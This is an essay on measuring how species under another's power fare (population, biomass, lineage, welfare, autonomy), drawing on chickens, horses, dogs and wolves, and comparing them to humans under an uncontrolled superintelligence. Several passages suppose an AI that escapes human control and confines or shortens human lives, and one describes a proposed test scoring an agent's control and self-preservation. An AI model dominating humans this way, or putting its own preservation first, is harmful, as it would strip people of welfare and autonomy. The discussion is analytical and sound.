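# Population, Biomass, Lineage, Welfare and Autonomy as Measures of How Dominated Species Fare

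## The five measures and the comparison with AI

The domestic chicken descends from the red junglefowl, a forest bird native to an area stretching from Southeast Asia to southwest China. *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region* (Olli, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2026) dates the oldest undisputed chicken bones, from Ban Non Wat in central Thailand, to 1650–1250 BCE. The chicken has since become the most numerous bird on Earth. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) puts the number alive in 2016 at 22.7 billion, about fifteen times the number of red-billed queleas, the most abundant wild bird.

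Most of the chickens that hatch each year live briefly and indoors. Broilers, the breeds raised for meat, typically hatch in incubators, grow up in climate-controlled sheds of up to 50,000 birds, and go to slaughter at five to seven weeks old. Red junglefowl in captivity live three to eleven years. Nobody has good worldwide figures for how many chickens live in such sheds. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of all land livestock are factory-farmed, describes that figure as very uncertain, and assumes about 90% for chickens.

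Two people could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about whether chickens have benefited from their dealings with humans, if one judges by the number of chickens and the other by what it is like to be a chicken.

The same disagreement can arise over any dominated species, meaning a species whose numbers, living conditions or survival depend mainly on the actions of a more powerful species, called the dominant power. Dominated species include farm animals, pets and many wild animals, such as tigers, which survive largely where people have set land aside for them. The term does not imply cruelty, and applies to well-loved dogs as well as caged hens.

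There are at least five ways to measure how such a species fares:

- Population is the number of individuals alive. The dog does very well here. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Homo Deus*, counts more than 400 million dogs against about 200,000 wild wolves.
- Biomass is the total weight of all living members of a group. Domestic cattle together weigh about 250 times as much as all elephants, according to Bennett and colleagues.
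- Lineage survival is the persistence of a line of descent, however few animals carry it on. Buskell, in *Human Success*, a book review, offers the horseshoe crab as the model case: only four species remain, but the line is extraordinarily old.
- Welfare is how well a life goes for the individual living it. The broiler does badly, since its breast muscle outgrows its legs and it often goes lame.
- Autonomy is control over one's own life, or a group's control over its own affairs. Wolves choose their mates and decide where to hunt, while a dog's owner usually settles both matters for the dog.

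Autonomy requires one more term, because a kind owner may rarely interfere with a dog but can still do so at any moment. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere "domination", whether or not that power is used. A dominated species, as defined above, depends on a stronger party. In Pettit's sense, the stronger party's power to interfere must also be unchecked.

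### Individual, population and lineage

The measures apply to different things. Welfare applies to individuals, since only an individual can feel pain or want something. Headcount and biomass apply to populations. Survival applies to a lineage, which can last for millions of years even if each member lives only a few months. Autonomy can apply to individuals or groups, since both a person and a nation can be free or unfree.

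Even within one species, a gain at one level need not be a gain at another. While the world's chicken population soared in the second half of the twentieth century, Finland's old local breeds nearly died out. Olli and colleagues describe how enthusiasts saved the last birds from remote villages in the 1970s, and ten family lines now survive. These birds can forage for themselves in summer, and they still sit on their eggs and look after their chicks. Commercial lines have lost half or more of the genetic diversity of ancestral breeds, and three companies supply 90% of the world's broiler chicks. The Finnish birds probably live better than the commercial ones.

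A gain for a species is also not necessarily a gain for its members. The existence of 22 billion other chickens does not make a chicken in a shed better off. Being alive benefits each additional bird only if its life is worth living for that bird, which is a claim about welfare that needs its own evidence.

### Describing a fate and judging it

There were 22.7 billion chickens alive in 2016. Calling the chicken a success because of that number assumes that more chickens is better, which no count of chickens can establish.

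Biologists and philosophers have debated this as a question of evolutionary success. Desmond and Ramsey (2023), in *Human success*, treat the concept as partly causal and measurable and partly ethical. They observe that the word can seem like neutral shorthand for a species' geographic range, its population or its share of what an ecosystem produces, but that it also has other meanings. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, looks for values that could underlie judging a species successful and finds difficulties with the candidates.

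The premise is easier to see when the species is our own. Desmond argues that population size and ecological dominance, two common measures of success for other species, are both unsatisfactory for humans. This seems right. If an AI system kept 20 billion people in small rooms, fed them well and killed them at age twenty, hardly anyone would call that a triumph for humanity, although the population would be more than double today's. Anyone who accepts headcount as a measure for chickens but rejects it for humans should explain the difference.

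Headcount still matters, because a species with no members has no welfare or autonomy. A population above zero is necessary for everything else on the list, but it is a mistake to treat it as the goal.

### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers dispute the meaning of welfare more than that of any of the other four measures. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), they have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families.

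Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, counting both how strong the feelings are and how long they last. For a broiler, the pain of lameness counts directly, while early slaughter counts only through the pleasant or unpleasant weeks the bird would otherwise have had. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked while their body floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

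On preference accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the individual gets what it wants. A hen with a strong urge to build a nest before laying is worse off in a bare cage, even if the cage never hurts her. But wants can change to fit the circumstances, and a keeper may be able to change them on purpose. If a breeder produced hens with no urge to nest, a larger share of their preferences would be satisfied in the same cage.

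Objective-list accounts, the third family, hold that some things are good for an individual whether or not it enjoys or wants them. Lists for humans tend to include knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom. A list for chickens might include health, room to move and raising young. These accounts avoid the problems raised by Nozick's machine and the altered hen, but somebody has to write the list and defend each entry, and each species needs its own list.

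If freedom counts as part of welfare, scoring autonomy separately counts it twice. Separate scores are still useful for comparing outcomes, because some of the hardest cases involve individuals who live comfortably but have no control over their lives, and a single combined score would hide their lack of control.

The choice between accounts of welfare makes little difference for a lame broiler in a crowded shed, since the bird is in pain, cannot do what it is motivated to do and lacks most of what any plausible list of goods would contain. The choice matters far more for a healthy, contented animal whose keeper decides everything, and it would matter in the same way for healthy, contented humans whose lives an AI system ran.

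### Why the question comes up about AI

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. If such systems existed and humans did not control them, humans would be a dominated species, because their numbers, living conditions and survival would depend mainly on the choices of a more powerful party. Nobody has observed this in humans, so people who want evidence look at similar cases from the past.

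Harari makes the best-known version of the comparison in *Homo Deus*, a book about the future of humanity. The first part is largely about animals because, he argues, human relations with animals are "the best model we have for future relations between superhumans and humans". He says anyone curious about how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people should start with how people treat less intelligent animals. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, but he values it because we can observe how people treat animals, whereas we can only imagine the alternatives.

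The passage concerns upgraded humans, and applying it to AI takes a further step, since an upgraded human might keep human motives and a computer program might have quite different ones. Harari takes that step elsewhere in the book, in a passage that the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes. He suggests that people have grown interested in the fate of lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one", and asks how we should value computer programs that surpass us in intelligence and power. Early reviewers also applied the book to AI. The Financial Times' *Planet of the Apps* (2016) asked of computers, "Will they treat us tomorrow as we treat chickens today?"

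Harari contrasts the collective success of farm animals with their individual suffering. By numbers, chickens, cattle and pigs are among the most successful large animals that have ever lived. In his view they have also suffered on a scale that no earlier animals had known, because farmers bred and housed them for human purposes and gave little weight to what they felt. They therefore did well on population, measured at the level of the group, but badly on welfare, measured at the level of the individual. Applied to AI, this contrast means that humans could be numerous and secure as a species and still have terrible lives.

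A hostile review of *Homo Deus* in spiked (2016) attributes the comparison to Harari's veganism and takes him to be certain that humanity's successors will treat humans as humans have treated animals. His motives do not affect whether the analogy is sound, and the claim that he is certain does not fit the text well. In the same chapter, Harari writes that historians have had little success at prophecy and that we should study the past to notice possibilities we would otherwise miss. He calls his own predictions an invitation to change the future. He therefore seems to offer the animal comparison as an example of what a dominant power can do to those beneath it, without assigning a probability to that outcome.

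Researchers have since taken up the comparison in work on AI. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists three partial precedents for relations between artificial superintelligence (ASI) and humans: humans and animals, humans and extraterrestrials, and ordinary humans and bioengineered superhumans. Only the first pair has ever existed, which supports Harari's point about observation.

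Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, turn the comparison into a proposed test. Their "Shepherd Test" scores a powerful agent from 0 to 1 on how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals, how far it controls what they do, how much it cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and how much it prioritizes its own preservation. The agent passes if its scores for use, control and self-preservation clear thresholds well above 0.5 and its score for care clears a threshold set between two bounds. A conscientious sheep farmer might well pass. Yet Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect an AI that passes to avoid "domesticating" humans, by which they mean manipulating human preferences or restricting human autonomy, and it is not obvious how a high score for control fits with that. All four scores also concern the conduct of the stronger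 party, so finding out how the weaker agents fared would take a separate measure.

### Reference classes

A more ambitious use of the animal record is to estimate probabilities from it. Forecasters often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. An insurer, for example, can estimate a new driver's chance of crashing from the share of similar drivers who crashed. Forecasters must decide which cases are similar enough to include, and they need a clear rule for which of those cases had the outcome. It is fairly clear whether a driver crashed, but forecasters can't count the species that fared well until someone chooses a measure of faring well.

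A toy example with six animals shows how the number of species that fared well depends on the measure and on how the cases are counted. Humans have largely determined the fortunes of the chicken, the dog, domestic cattle, the wolf, the lion and the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that numbered 3 to 5 billion in the 1800s before people hunted it to extinction. If faring well means growing in number under human power, three of the six fared well. If it means that the lineage still exists, five did. The number of cases is also open to argument, because dogs descend from wolves. Someone who treats the two as one lineage has five cases, of which four survive.

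Welfare belongs to individuals, so the forecaster also has to decide whether to count each species once or each animal once. By Harari's figures for dogs and cattle and the count of chickens by Bennett and colleagues, chickens make up about 92% of the animals now alive in this set. If each animal counts once, the answer to "how do members of these species usually fare?" depends almost entirely on chickens, and the lion and the wolf barely affect it.

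Two people can therefore draw opposite lessons for humanity from the same record without either being wrong about animals. One counts species and looks at lineage survival, sees that most species under human power still exist, and concludes that humans would probably survive under a superintelligence. The other counts individuals and looks at welfare, sees that most animals under human power live in sheds, and concludes that humans should expect something dreadful. Learning more about animals will not settle their disagreement, because they haven't agreed on which outcome they are trying to predict.

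## Population size and biomass

Nobody has ever counted the members of most species, although counting them sounds easier than judging how they feel. Published totals mix real counts with estimates and statistical models, and totals for wild animals rely far more on models than totals for farm animals do.

### Where the numbers come from

Livestock numbers come mostly from governments. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gathers national farm statistics and publishes a "stock" for each species. Our World in Data explains that a stock is the number of animals present in a country at the time of the count, and that FAO prefers the survey closest to the start of the year when a country runs several. FAO estimates stocks for countries that report nothing. Some countries report a single total for all poultry, which FAO counts as chickens, so the world chicken figure includes an unknown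 number of ducks and turkeys.

Wild mammals are much harder to count. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, found global population reports for only 392 species of land mammal, about 6% of the total. Nearly all came from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of extinction risk. They estimated the populations of another 4,413 species with a machine-learning model, trained on the 392, that predicts a species' numbers from traits such as body mass, position in the food chain and range size. They left out about 1,500 species with too little data, reasoning that such species are usually rare and weigh little in total.

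To get biomass from population counts, researchers multiply the number of animals in each species by their average body mass, then add up the species. The average has to include the young as well as adults. For humans, Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) multiplies 7.95 billion people by 50 kg to get 398 million tonnes (Mt). Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, assume about 54 kg and get 430 ± 20 Mt. The extra 4 kg per person adds about 30 Mt, which is more than the best estimate for all wild land mammals combined.

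Even the number of pets is uncertain. The biomass estimate for dogs assumes nearly a billion dogs at 22 kg each, more than twice Harari's figure of 400 million. About a quarter of that billion live in rural China, where the source assumes one dog for every 2.9 people, and the total includes feral dogs as well as pets. Our World in Data was skeptical at first but now considers a billion reasonable, though on the high side.

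Ecologists also dispute the wild mammal figures. Luca Santini and colleagues objected that the Red List's population reports are unsuitable for estimating biomass, and proposed multiplying locally measured densities by the size of each species' range. That method gives 55 Mt for just 158 species, more than double the 2023 paper's 22 Mt for all wild land mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that it would also mean eastern gray kangaroos outnumber Australians by 20 to 1, and that there are ten times as many blue wildebeest as decades of expert surveys have found. Researchers tend to study animals where they are abundant, so scaling up local densities overestimates the total.

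This reply seems convincing for large animals that people survey often, but it gives less support to the figures for small, unsurveyed ones. The 392 species with reports make up about 55% of the estimated weight, and the other 45% comes from a model based on a non-random sample. Estimates for single species can also change a lot between papers. The same team has since cut its estimate for wild boar from 30 million to 20 million.

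### Mammals since 1850

In the early 1970s, the ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens estimated the weight of life on Earth, leaving out bacteria and fungi. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to cover every major group and reported the results in tonnes of carbon. Multiplying its animal figures by six gives the animals' approximate live weight, which can be compared with the 2023 figures.

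| Group | Bar-On and colleagues, 2018 (Mt) | Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023 (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock mammals | about 600 | 630 |
| Humans | about 360 | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | about 24 | 40 (range 20–80) |
| Wild land mammals | about 18 | 20 (range 13–38) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Even at the upper end of both, wild mammals would weigh less than a third as much as humans, so the dispute over methods does not change the overall conclusion.

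*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) extends the estimates back to the 1850s, when wild mammals weighed roughly 200 Mt, about the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The combined biomass of humans and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 Mt, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. The Weizmann Institute of Science, the lead researchers' institute, puts the fall at 200 to 60 Mt, or about 70%, in its statement *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The paper's less precise "more than 2-fold" is probably better, because there is so little data on wild animals in the nineteenth century.

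Most of the loss was among marine mammals, whose biomass fell from about 130 Mt to 40 Mt, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. Only about 2% of marine mammal species went extinct over the same period, so a list of extinctions would show almost none of this loss. Great whale numbers have only partly recovered, although commercial hunting has been banned for about 40 years.

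Estimates for earlier periods are even less certain. Our World in Data puts the biomass of land mammals 100,000 years ago at about 120 Mt, essentially all of it wild. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes media and advocacy groups for largely ignoring how uncertain such baselines are, although the scientists who produced them acknowledged the uncertainty.

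The result also depends on which group is weighed. The total weight of land mammals has roughly quadrupled since 1850, with all of the growth in humans and the animals they own. Judged by weight, mammals as a whole would have fared better under human power than at any earlier time in their history. The growth required fertilizer, fossil fuels and high-yielding crops, which together supplied mammals with far more food energy than wild ecosystems ever had.

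### Poultry and wild birds

Poultry outweigh wild birds, but by an uncertain margin. Poultry biomass is usually estimated at about 30 Mt. Bar-On and colleagues estimated wild bird biomass in two ways. They got 24 Mt by multiplying an estimated 200 to 400 billion birds by an average weight of 80 grams, and 5 Mt by extrapolating from the densities and body masses of about 900 species. They used the geometric mean of the two figures, about 11 Mt.

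Wild birds make up between 14% and 44% of all bird biomass, depending on the estimation method. Rosenberg and colleagues use a lower figure of about 3 Mt for wild birds, which would make their share 9%. A geometric mean is a sensible way to combine estimates that differ by a factor of five, but it does not reduce the uncertainty.

Wild birds probably outnumber chickens, although they weigh less in total because they are very small. Estimates of the world's wild bird population range from about 50 billion to several hundred billion, compared with fewer than 30 billion chickens. The chicken is still the most numerous single species of bird.

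### Different winners

The same reversal occurs across the animal kingdom, because a few large animals can outweigh many small ones. The table below ranks eight species by number. The figures for chickens and cattle come from FAO's farm statistics, and those for wild mammals from Greenspoon and colleagues.

| Species | Alive at one time | Combined weight (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 27 billion | about 30 (all poultry) |
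| Human | 8 billion | 390–430 |
| Cattle | about 1.5 billion | 420 |
| Dog | up to 1 billion | 15–20 |
| White-tailed deer | 45 million | 2.7 |
| Crabeater seal | 10 million | 2 |
| African savanna elephant | 0.5 million | 1.3 |
| Fin whale | 0.1 million | 8 |

Chickens are by far the most numerous, but by total weight cattle and humans roughly tie for first and chickens are a distant third. Fin whales are the least numerous, but their combined weight is greater than that of the deer, seals and elephants put together. Bats make up about two-thirds of all individual wild land mammals but less than a tenth of their total weight.

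Biomass is useful to ecologists because it gives a rough idea of how much food a group of animals needs and how much it affects its surroundings, and because it lets them compare animals as different in size as shrews and elephants. As a measure of how well a species is doing, though, it always rises when animals get heavier, even when the extra weight harms them. Breeders have made broilers grow faster and heavier, which adds to the biomass of chickens but also makes many of them lame. Humanity's biomass likewise rises when people become obese.

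### Animals alive and animals killed

The figures so far are stocks, the number or weight of animals alive at one moment. Flows, the number born or killed in a year, can be much larger for farm animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* reports that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, based on FAO data. These included 4.2 billion ducks, more than the sheep, pigs and cows combined. Chickens account for most of the rest. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* notes that people now kill more than ten times as many chickens a year as in 1960.

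If a population is roughly steady, stock and flow together give the average length of a life:

average lifespan ≈ number alive ÷ number dying each year

FAO reports that 27.2 billion chickens were alive in 2023 and 76.3 billion were slaughtered for meat that year. Dividing the number alive by the number slaughtered per year gives 0.36 years, or about 130 days.

The formula is very inaccurate when a population is young and growing. About 8 billion humans are alive and some 62 million die each year, which would imply an average lifespan of 130 years. The error is much smaller for chickens, because their numbers grow by only a few percent a year and each generation lasts only months.

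The average of 130 days is much longer than the five to seven weeks that a typical broiler lives. Part of the gap comes from the 8.4 billion laying hens in FAO's count, which usually live for more than a year. Without them, the stock is 18.8 billion birds and the average is about 90 days, which is still too long for broilers. If 76.3 billion broilers each lived six weeks, only about 9 billion would be alive at any one time. Slower-growing village birds and breeding flocks explain some of the remaining 10 billion, but FAO has probably also overcounted the living birds, for instance by including other poultry. The 130-day average is therefore likely too high, and the typical chicken lives far less than that in any case.

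Counts of living birds include almost no male chicks of the laying breeds, and slaughter statistics leave them out. Hatcheries kill roughly 7 billion of these chicks a year, usually on the day they hatch, because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

The choice between stock and flow also changes what counts as a typical chicken. Nearly one in three chickens alive today is a laying hen, but more than nine in ten of the chickens that farmers kill in a year are broilers, which live quite different lives from laying hens.

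People keep around 1.5 billion cattle and slaughter about 300 million a year, so the average animal lives about five years. Chickens outnumber cattle by about 18 to 1 among animals alive at any one time, but by about 250 to 1 among animals slaughtered each year. The difference between the two industries is therefore much larger for someone who cares about how many lives farmers cut short than for someone who cares about how many animals are living on farms now.

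One number can also change without the other. If farmers switched from broilers that took six weeks to grow to ones that took nine, and produced the same number of birds, the number alive at any moment would rise by half while the number killed stayed the same. The only change would be that each bird lived three weeks longer, but the headcount alone would suggest that farmers were raising more chickens.

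### When the use disappears

Chickens are numerous because people want to eat them. A species' numbers can fall when its keepers no longer need it, as happened with horses in America.

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Growing feed for working animals took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Trucks and tractors then took over the hauling and plowing. Farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and more than 4 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of horses and mules fell to about 3 million, nearly 90% below its peak.

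The horse population collapsed through millions of separate decisions about costs. Tractors needed no feed when idle, and the land that had grown oats and hay could grow crops to sell. Farmers bred fewer foals, let old horses die without replacing them, and sold others for slaughter, some to makers of pet food. On a graph, the collapse looks much like an extermination, although no one had set out to get rid of horses.

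The number of horses later recovered somewhat because people found new uses for them. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated about 6.6 million in 2023, most of them used for recreation, showing and racing. Its survey covers different animals from the old farm counts, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The average horse now quite plausibly has an easier life than one that pulled a wagon in 1915. If so, the average horse's welfare improved over a century in which the population fell.

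A dominant power generally seems to keep about as many animals as it has a use for, but usefulness protects a population only if somebody has both the means and the incentive to replace the animals they take. Whales were useful, yet whalers hunted them nearly to extinction because they did not own the whales and could not breed them. A cattle farmer has to spare some cows to have a herd next year, whereas a whaler who spares a whale may be leaving it for a competitor.

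The rule also fails for animals that nobody keeps. Rats and house mice flourish in cities even though people spend a lot of money trying to kill them. White-tailed deer have recovered greatly in North America over the past century, and Greenspoon and colleagues suggest that they have likely benefited from the decline of wolves. Some of the most successful wild species under human power have prospered as a side effect of human activity.

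### The health of early farmers

A population can also grow while its members become less healthy even when no other species keeps them. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, when perhaps a few million people were alive. Ten thousand years later there were roughly 200 million, yet many archaeologists think the early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them.

Much of the evidence is in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, which compares skeletons from before and after the shift to farming in many regions. People at Dickson Mounds in Illinois took up intensive maize farming around 1150 CE. Afterward, tooth enamel defects, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth, became about 50% more common. Bone changes that the researchers attributed to anemia became about four times as common, and signs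 of bone infection became about three times as common.

James Wood and colleagues challenged this reading in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). They argued mainly that a cemetery is a sample of the dead, not the living. Bone takes weeks or months to react to disease, so a child who dies of an infection within days leaves an unmarked skeleton, while one who survives it and lives another thirty years may still have lesions at death. More lesions could therefore mean that more people survived illness. Average age at death is also misleading, because a growing population has many children, so its cemeteries contain more young skeletons even if chances of survival have not changed.

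Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier people, early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than predicted, which suggests poorer food or more disease in childhood. Using DNA helps rule out the possibility that farmers were shorter because of their ancestry. However, the sample is small for such a long period, and genetic predictions of height are less accurate for ancient people than for modern ones.

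Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and taken up farming. Women in the more settled groups had more children, but health was worse and more of the children died. The extra births outweighed the extra deaths, so a population living this way could grow even though its members were sicker.

On balance, the older view that health declined looks roughly right, at least for many of the places studied, though the size of the decline is hard to measure from bones. Both sides agree that the population grew. A species can multiply for thousands of years while its members get shorter and sicker, as long as enough of them live to have children.

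### Humans under AI, by headcount

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared people to horses, suggesting that machines might reduce the role of human workers much as tractors had reduced the role of horses. But farmers owned the horses and decided how many foals to breed, whereas people own property and make their own decisions about having children. If people under a superintelligence kept enough land and energy to support themselves, their numbers would not have to depend on whether the AI had any use for them. If they lost those resources, the comparison with horses would become much more relevant.

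Measured by headcount, extinction is the worst possible outcome for humans, but a reserve of a million people would be almost as bad, since it would mean losing about 99.99% of the present population. The score would be the same whether or not the million were healthy, free and glad to be alive. It would also be the same whether an AI had killed billions of people or people had gradually chosen to have fewer children, as long as the same number remained.

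One could instead score population on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold drop counts the same. Going from 8 billion people to a million would then be a loss of about four steps, while going from a million to zero would be an infinite loss. This fits the common intuition that the last survivors matter more than their share of the population. But that intuition is about keeping humanity going, so the logarithmic scale mixes lineage into a measure of population.

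A superintelligence that kept 50 billion people for its own purposes would score very well on both population size and biomass, however it treated them. It could even shorten their lives without lowering the score. A steady population of 8 billion with an average lifespan of 70 years has about 114 million deaths a year. If the AI cut the average lifespan to 30 years and raised births to match, about 267 million people would die each year, but the population would stay at 8 billion.

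## Survival of the evolutionary lineage

A species that falls from a billion animals to a thousand has lost almost all of its population, but it is no worse off by the measure of lineage survival. Biologists also use "evolutionary success" to mean the number of gene copies, and people who call the chicken a success often conflate this with lineage survival.

### Success as copied genes

Natural selection favors gene variants that leave more copies than their rivals. Suppose half the hens in a flock carry a variant that makes them guard their eggs more closely, and carriers raise three daughters for every two that other hens raise. If each daughter has the same variant as her mother, the carriers' share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and to 69% in the next. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) popularized this sense of success, in which a gene succeeds if it leaves many copies,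 for whatever reason.

That arithmetic leaves out how the hens feel. Pain probably evolved because animals that felt it avoided injuries and so left more offspring, but feelings and reproduction are only loosely connected in the wild. A female cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population about two of her offspring live to breed. The connection is even looser on farms, where breeders decide which animals reproduce. A genetic variant that makes broilers grow fast enough to go lame can spread to billions of birds.

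Genes can also multiply after their lineage has ended. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, but they had interbred with modern humans, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa inherited roughly 2% of their DNA from them. Across billions of people, that is equivalent in quantity to the DNA of more than 100 million Neanderthals. By most estimates, no more than some tens of thousands of Neanderthals were ever alive at once, so measured by gene copies, they are doing better now than they ever did before they went extinct.

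### The domestication bargain

The journalist Stephen Budiansky's *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) makes the best-known case that domestication was good for the animals. In his account, wild animals started the association by scavenging around human settlements, where they found food and some protection from predators. Animals that lost their fear of people did well, and some of their descendants became livestock and pets. As evidence of the benefit, Budiansky argues that domesticated species have multiplied while most wild ones have dwindled. *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a sympathetic review in First Things, describes species that "pegged their fortunes to human beings" and now cannot survive without us.

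Palmer (1997), in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, compares this supposed bargain with the social contracts of political philosophy. In Thomas Hobbes's version, free and equal people give up some of their liberty to a ruler in return for protection. Domesticated animals also gave up liberty and got protection, but they could not consent because they could not understand the terms. Palmer rejects the replies that animals consented tacitly by taking the benefits, or that they would have agreed if they had understood, arguing that consent means nothing without an alternative. Most domesticated animals can no longer live in the wild, whereas Hobbes's subjects could at least disobey a ruler who threatened their lives.

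Palmer also doubts that a species can be better or worse off. She asks whether humanity would be better off if beings from space bred huge numbers of humans to be fat and docile and to have large babies. Individual animals can gain, but on very different terms. A pet gets food and protection for life, while a farm animal gets them until slaughter.

These objections seem decisive against the word "contract", which suggests that animals agreed to human power over them. They are weaker against the historical account, since bold scavengers could have outbred shy ones without any agreement, though Palmer notes that Budiansky's account is one of many and that the evidence may never settle the matter. A wolf that fed near a camp 15,000 years ago may well have benefited, but that is no reason to think that a hen in a shed benefits today. Even the bargain's defenders allow that people can break it.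 The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who tentatively proposed a similar contract, thought that mechanized, impersonal farming could break it, and most broiler sheds seem to fit that description.

### Three species and their wild relatives

The last known aurochs, the wild ox from which cattle descend, died in a Polish forest in 1627. Hunters had killed many aurochs, and farmers had taken much of their land, partly to graze cattle. If cattle and aurochs form one lineage, it survives in about 1.5 billion cattle, but if the wild ox was a separate lineage, people destroyed it and kept a tame offshoot. The Red List uses the second definition and classes the aurochs as extinct. On Budiansky's account, one could say that cattle, unlike aurochs, accepted the bargain of domestication, but domestic herds helped to push out the aurochs.

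Dogs and wolves do equally well by lineage survival because both still exist, although dogs are far more numerous. Anders Bergström and colleagues (2022) compared dogs with 72 ancient wolf genomes and found no population that matched the dog's direct ancestors, so today's wolves are more like the dog's cousins than its parents. People wiped out the wolves of Britain and Japan and nearly all of those in the United States outside Alaska. Wolves survived as a species because their range was enormous, and legal protection has since allowed them to return to some places.

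The red junglefowl also survives, and the Red List does not class it as threatened, but domestic chickens roam near its forests and breed with it, gradually replacing its wild ancestry. *Historic samples reveal loss of wild genotype through domestic chicken introgression* (Wu, Forcina and colleagues, 2023) compared the genomes of 51 chickens with those of 63 junglefowl, most of them museum specimens collected between 1874 and 1939. It estimates that modern wild birds get around 20–50% of their ancestry from domestic chickens. The share is uncertain because the estimate rests on 15 modern birds, and a second method gave 83–96% for those from northern Thailand, northeast India and southwest China. The second method gave 30–70% when the comparison used only commercial breeds.

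Wu and colleagues also report that heterozygosity, the share of sites at which a bird's two copies of its DNA differ, fell about tenfold, from 0.047 in the historic birds to 0.0046 in the modern ones. A drop that large is hard to believe, because a figure near 5% would be extraordinary for any bird and damage in century-old DNA can look like real variation, although the team took steps to correct for it. The evidence for interbreeding is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of that size.

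If the interbreeding continues, the junglefowl could keep its name, its range and its numbers while most of its distinctive genes disappear. Wu and colleagues accept that domestic genes might help wild populations to persist. Biologists have not agreed on how much of the old genome must remain for the wild lineage to count as having survived.

### Billions of birds from a few ancestors

The wild birds matter to chicken breeders because commercial flocks carry little genetic variety for their size. In *Genome-wide assessment of worldwide chicken SNP genetic diversity*, Muir, Wong and colleagues (2008) estimated that these flocks have lost half or more of their ancestors' diversity. They tested 2,580 birds, 1,440 of them commercial, at about 2,500 places in the genome where chickens vary. They then reconstructed how common each gene variant would have been in a hypothetical ancestral population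 and estimated how many variants each modern line lacked.

Most of the loss happened early, because the industry's founders used few breeds. All commercial white-egg lines descend from the White Leghorn, and the male side of the broiler cross descends from Cornish stock. Companies narrow the lines further by selecting a small number of birds at the top of a breeding pyramid and multiplying them over three or four generations. Since one bird can have more than 200 offspring in each generation, it can have over a million descendants. Muir and colleagues calculate that a company could not recover the rare ancestral variants even by merging all its lines.

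The loss looks smaller, at least for broilers, when measured by how much two copies of the genome differ on average. Bertram, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic analysis of the Ixworth chicken*, found that two copies differ at 0.41% of sites in junglefowl, 0.33–0.36% in two broiler lines and 0.18–0.22% in two layer lines. By this measure, broilers have 12–20% less variety than junglefowl, and layers have about 50% less. The two results are compatible because rare variants disappear first and contribute little to the average difference.

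Headcount is also a poor guide to genetic diversity in small flocks. *The SYNBREED chicken diversity panel* (Malomane, Simianer and colleagues, 2019) compared 174 chicken populations and found the most diversity in village and local birds from Africa, Asia and South America. Hobbyists' breeds in Germany, kept in small closed flocks, had much less. *Genome-Wide SNP Analysis Reveals the Population Structure and the Conservation Status* (2020) found that 23 local Italian breeds were generally less diverse than commercial stocks.

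Low genetic variety leaves a population more exposed to new diseases. Muir and colleagues cite the American corn blight of 1970, which spread because so many farmers had planted corn with the same inherited weakness. But low variety does not show that a lineage is failing. Two people chosen at random differ at only about 0.1% of DNA sites, less variety than Bertram and colleagues found in white layers.

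### Phylogenetic diversity and the EDGE score

Counting surviving species treats the loss of one mouse species among dozens of similar ones as equal to the loss of the only platypus species. *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity* (Faith, 1992) proposed a measure that distinguishes these losses. The phylogenetic diversity of a set of species is the total length of the branches that join them on the evolutionary tree, usually in millions of years. Species that have evolved separately for a long time are likely to have more unique features, so branch length is used to estimate the variety of features. *The Role of the Phylogenetic Diversity Measure, PD, in Bio-informatics* (Faith, 2007) stresses that the total includes the branches back to the root of the tree. Even a single surviving species therefore has a score above zero.

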